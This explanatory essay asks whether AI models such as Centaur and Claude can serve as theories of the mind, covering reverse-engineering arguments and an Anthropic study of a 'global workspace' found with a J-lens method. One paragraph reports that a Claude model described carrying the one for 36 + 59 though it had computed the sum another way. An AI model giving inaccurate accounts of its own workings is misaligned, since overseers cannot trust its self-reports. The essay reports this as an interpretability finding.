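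Binz's group can answer part of this criticism, because they present turning Centaur into a theory of the mind as future work. They also showed how a model can be useful without being a theory. In one experiment, people chose between two products using ratings from experts of differing reliability. The researchers used another language model to generate a simple rule for how people decide. They then used the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not to improve the rule, until it predicted about as well as Centaur. They needed Centaur only to show how much of the behaviour was predictable, so it did not matter how Centaur itself worked.

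### Two ways to sort a list

Even a perfect imitation of behaviour would leave the mechanism open. Suppose two programs sort the list 5, 2, 4, 1. One uses insertion sort, which takes each number in turn and moves it left to its proper place:

5 2 4 1 → 2 5 4 1 → 2 4 5 1 → 1 2 4 5

The other uses merge sort, which sorts small groups and then combines them:

5 2 4 1 → 2 5 | 1 4 → 1 2 4 5

Insertion sort and merge sort give the same output for every list, so comparing their answers can't tell them apart, but timing them can. On 1,000 numbers in random order, insertion sort makes about 250,000 comparisons and merge sort fewer than 10,000.

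In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of its Claude models calculated 36 + 59. One group of internal steps estimated the answer while another worked out its last digit. Asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. Its answer and explanation were both human-like, but it had not used the method it described.

Brain recordings may not solve this problem, because a network and a brain can be correlated for uninteresting reasons. Researchers record brain activity while people read or play a game, give a network the same material, and check how well the network's internal activity predicts the recordings. Networks trained on images or text often do well. Binz's team found that Centaur predicted brain scans better than the original Llama, although it wasn't trained on brain data. But if activity in both the network and the brain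 rises with sentence length, each will help to predict the other even if they have nothing else in common.

### Porcelain and computers

In *Modern Alchemy*, Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij (2025) argue that inferring a shared mechanism from such correlations confuses two kinds of reverse engineering. (Olivia Guest and Iris van Rooij were also among those who called AI systems "decoys".) They illustrate one kind, reverse engineering a substance, with porcelain. European potters spent centuries trying to match the white, translucent ceramics of Jingdezhen in China. Success meant making a product with all the properties that mattered. An alchemist in Saxony produced true porcelain in 1708, and in 1794 an English potter made bone china, which contains the ash of cattle bones.

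Bone china has properties similar to those of Chinese porcelain but is made from a different recipe. A substance can therefore match another well enough to replace it without showing how the other was made.

Reverse engineering a computer has a different aim. Guest and her co-authors give the example of the Soviet bloc, which copied IBM's System/360 in order to run IBM's programs. A copy could do that with different components. Most researchers who compare networks with brains believe that the mind is a kind of computation and that different machinery can carry out the same computation. Guest and her co-authors point out that these researchers contradict themselves if they treat a structural resemblance to the brain as proof that a network performs the same computation.

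This is a good argument against treating resemblance as proof, but a weaker one against treating it as evidence, because some resemblances are much more likely if two systems work alike. Whether a particular resemblance is one of these depends on how many other explanations researchers have ruled out.

Carvalho and Lampinen (2025), in *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science*, explain how to rule out more of them. They want psychologists to use AI models that perform the same tasks as people, and to test each model in increasingly realistic conditions. Simple experiments often can't separate rival theories. For example, when people learn which response goes with each of two or three pictures, their behaviour fits both learning from reward and a simpler process of association helped by working memory. With more pictures, working memory becomes overloaded and the two theories make different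 predictions, much as a long list separates the sorting programs.

Researchers can also use models to settle disputes about the brain, even when the models are not copies of it. Neuroscientists had disagreed for years about whether people need the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, to pick the odd one out from a set of objects. Some studies found that damage to the region made the task harder, and others did not. Tyler Bonnen and colleagues ran the pictures from the earlier experiments through vision networks. They found that people needed the region only when a network's representation of the pictures was not enough to find the odd object. The earlier studies had reached different results because their pictures differed in difficulty.

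Carvalho and Lampinen want models that start from a theory, and they do not defend models like Centaur as explanations. They think "black-box" models trained to reproduce experimental data may still help in designing experiments.

They also cite a principle that harder tasks leave fewer possible solutions, so systems that succeed at them should be more alike. This is plausible, but Stockfish and AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess in very different ways. Difficulty narrows the range of solutions but can still leave more than one, so researchers eventually have to look inside a model to learn which one it uses.

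### The global workspace

To compare a model's internal workings with a mind's, researchers need a theory of how the mind is organised. One influential candidate is global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. In this theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, such as recognising faces, parsing sentences and keeping balance. Most information stays within the process that handles it, but a little enters a shared workspace, which makes it available to all the processes at once.

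Someone who is driving and talking may steer without thinking about it. If they smell smoke, they can use that information in many ways: they can mention it, remember it, look for its source and decide to pull over. According to the theory, being conscious of the smell, in the sense of being able to use and report it, consists of that information entering the workspace. Not all neuroscientists accept the theory, and some think it leaves out what experience feels like.

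In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for something similar in Claude. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic published a summary, *A global workspace in language models*, on 6 July 2026.

### Finding what a model could say

A transformer processes text in layers. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, which every layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score for every token that might come next. In the middle layers, the list also holds information that may never appear in the model's output.

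Gurnee's team wanted to find the information that the model *could* put into words. They measured how a tiny change in the numbers at one layer affects the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones, and averaged the effects over 1,000 texts. If *h* is the list of numbers, *J* the table of average effects and *W* the model's usual conversion into token scores, then, apart from some rescaling,

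scores = *W* × *J* × *h*.

The researchers call this method the J-lens, after the Jacobian, the mathematical name for such a table. The averaging picks out words the model is generally ready to output, rather than those that happen to affect its output in one text. When the model processes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens gives a high score in the middle layers to "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

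A high score alone doesn't show that the model uses the information, so the researchers also changed it. Suppose the list had only two numbers, 3 for "spider" and 1 for "ant". Swapping the concepts would change (3, 1) to (1, 3). When the researchers made the equivalent swap in Claude, its answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions that needed a similar unstated intermediate step, swaps produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

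They then split the model's internal representation of a concept into the part that the J-lens picks up, which they call its J-space component, and the rest. The J-space component made up only 6 to 7% of the variation. When the model was asked to name something it was thinking of, swapping this component for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

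### Tests of a workspace

A workspace should make one piece of information available for many purposes. When the researchers swapped "France" for "China" in questions about the country's capital, language and continent, the answers all changed to match. But across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked only 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. It worked best for countries and badly for numbers, perhaps because the model handles small numbers elsewhere or because the J-lens doesn't capture them well.

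People can also hold something in mind on purpose. When Claude was asked to copy a sentence about a painting while concentrating on citrus fruits, "orange" appeared in the J-lens. When it was asked to work out 3² − 2 while copying, "nine" appeared in earlier layers and "seven" in later ones. Telling it to ignore a concept made that concept more active than not mentioning it, as happens to people who try not to think of a white bear.

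The theory also predicts that routine processing continues without the workspace. To test this, the researchers gave Claude passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French". Claude then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

Removing the ten most active J-lens concepts at every token had a similarly selective effect. In the strongest version, the model scored almost zero on questions that needed an unstated intermediate step, but it could still judge whether a review was positive and find answers in a text. Its performance on school mathematics problems fell less when it could write out its working, presumably because it did not have to hold the intermediate results internally.

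One experiment closely follows a test that psychologists use on people. Claude read a passage that implied a country without naming it, and was told either to name that country or to name a different one. Removing the implied country from the early part of the workspace hardly affected Claude's ability to name it. But when Claude was supposed to name a different country, it gave the implied one about five times as often as it did without the removal. In people, suppressing an obvious response also seems to need conscious control.

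### Where the resemblance ends

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuroscientific version of the theory, compared Claude with the brain at Anthropic's invitation. They and their colleagues find many parallels but also important differences (*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026).

| Feature of the human workspace | What the researchers found in Claude |
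|---|---|
| Contents that people can report and reason with | Strong evidence |
| Small capacity, often put at three or four items | About six unrelated words across all layers, and one or two in any single layer |
| Sudden, all-or-nothing entry ("ignition") | A similar switch in one experiment |
| Separate specialised modules | No evidence |
| Feedback loops that keep information active | None while the model processes a token, though it can reread what it has written |
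| Neurons with long-range connections | No dedicated units; the same ones also carry other information |

The evidence for ignition came from giving Claude a blend of two country names. In the early layers, its internal activity reflected the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the layers, the activity settled on one country or the other and switched abruptly when the proportions passed a threshold. Brains respond similarly to a barely visible stimulus, but in a brain the signal also amplifies itself through feedback.

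Dehaene and Naccache add that Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations. They still consider the finding a landmark, because nobody built the workspace in. They suggest that a workspace may be a general solution to the problem of flexible thinking, which both evolution and training can find. If so, the finding counts against the strong reading, since engineers would have obtained one feature of the mind's architecture without designing it. However, the engineers did design the list of numbers that every layer can read and add to, which makes sharing information much easier. Training added the division between a small part that the model can report and reason with and a much larger part that it can't.

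### Checks from outside Anthropic

Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see Claude, and outsiders can't repeat the main experiments because the company doesn't publish its models' parameters. Dehaene and Naccache also have a stake in the result because it supports their own theory. The most useful checks therefore come from the other commentators, although Anthropic invited them too.

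Patrick Butlin and three co-authors, who study the possibility of AI consciousness, accept that Claude has some representations with a special role in reporting and reasoning. They are less sure that these representations form a single system with a shared input route and shared effects. The J-lens selects representations by their influence on the model's output, so it is not very surprising that they influence many processes, and they might do so by separate routes. Stronger evidence would be a mechanism that carries most of the J-space's contents from one token to another. So far, Gurnee's team has found only parts of the network that favour such contents on average.

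Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies how language models work internally, tried the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller Chinese model whose parameters are public. He reports that the main effects appeared, though some were weak. Swapping concepts changed what the model said it was thinking of, and instructions to hold something in mind had a moderate effect. The experiments on planning rhymes and on arithmetic failed, perhaps because of mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is less capable.

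Nanda's results for questions with an intermediate step suggest another explanation for some of the swaps. The model's representations of France and Paris may overlap, so replacing "France" could change the answer directly rather than through a step of reasoning. In Claude, swapping the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model does reason in steps. In Qwen, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy to require separate steps.

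He is convinced that language models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the J-lens gives an imperfect view of it. He takes no strong position on whether this memory resembles the human global workspace. Working memory is a much less specific feature than a global workspace, since almost any system that reasons in several steps would need it, even one that otherwise works nothing like a person.
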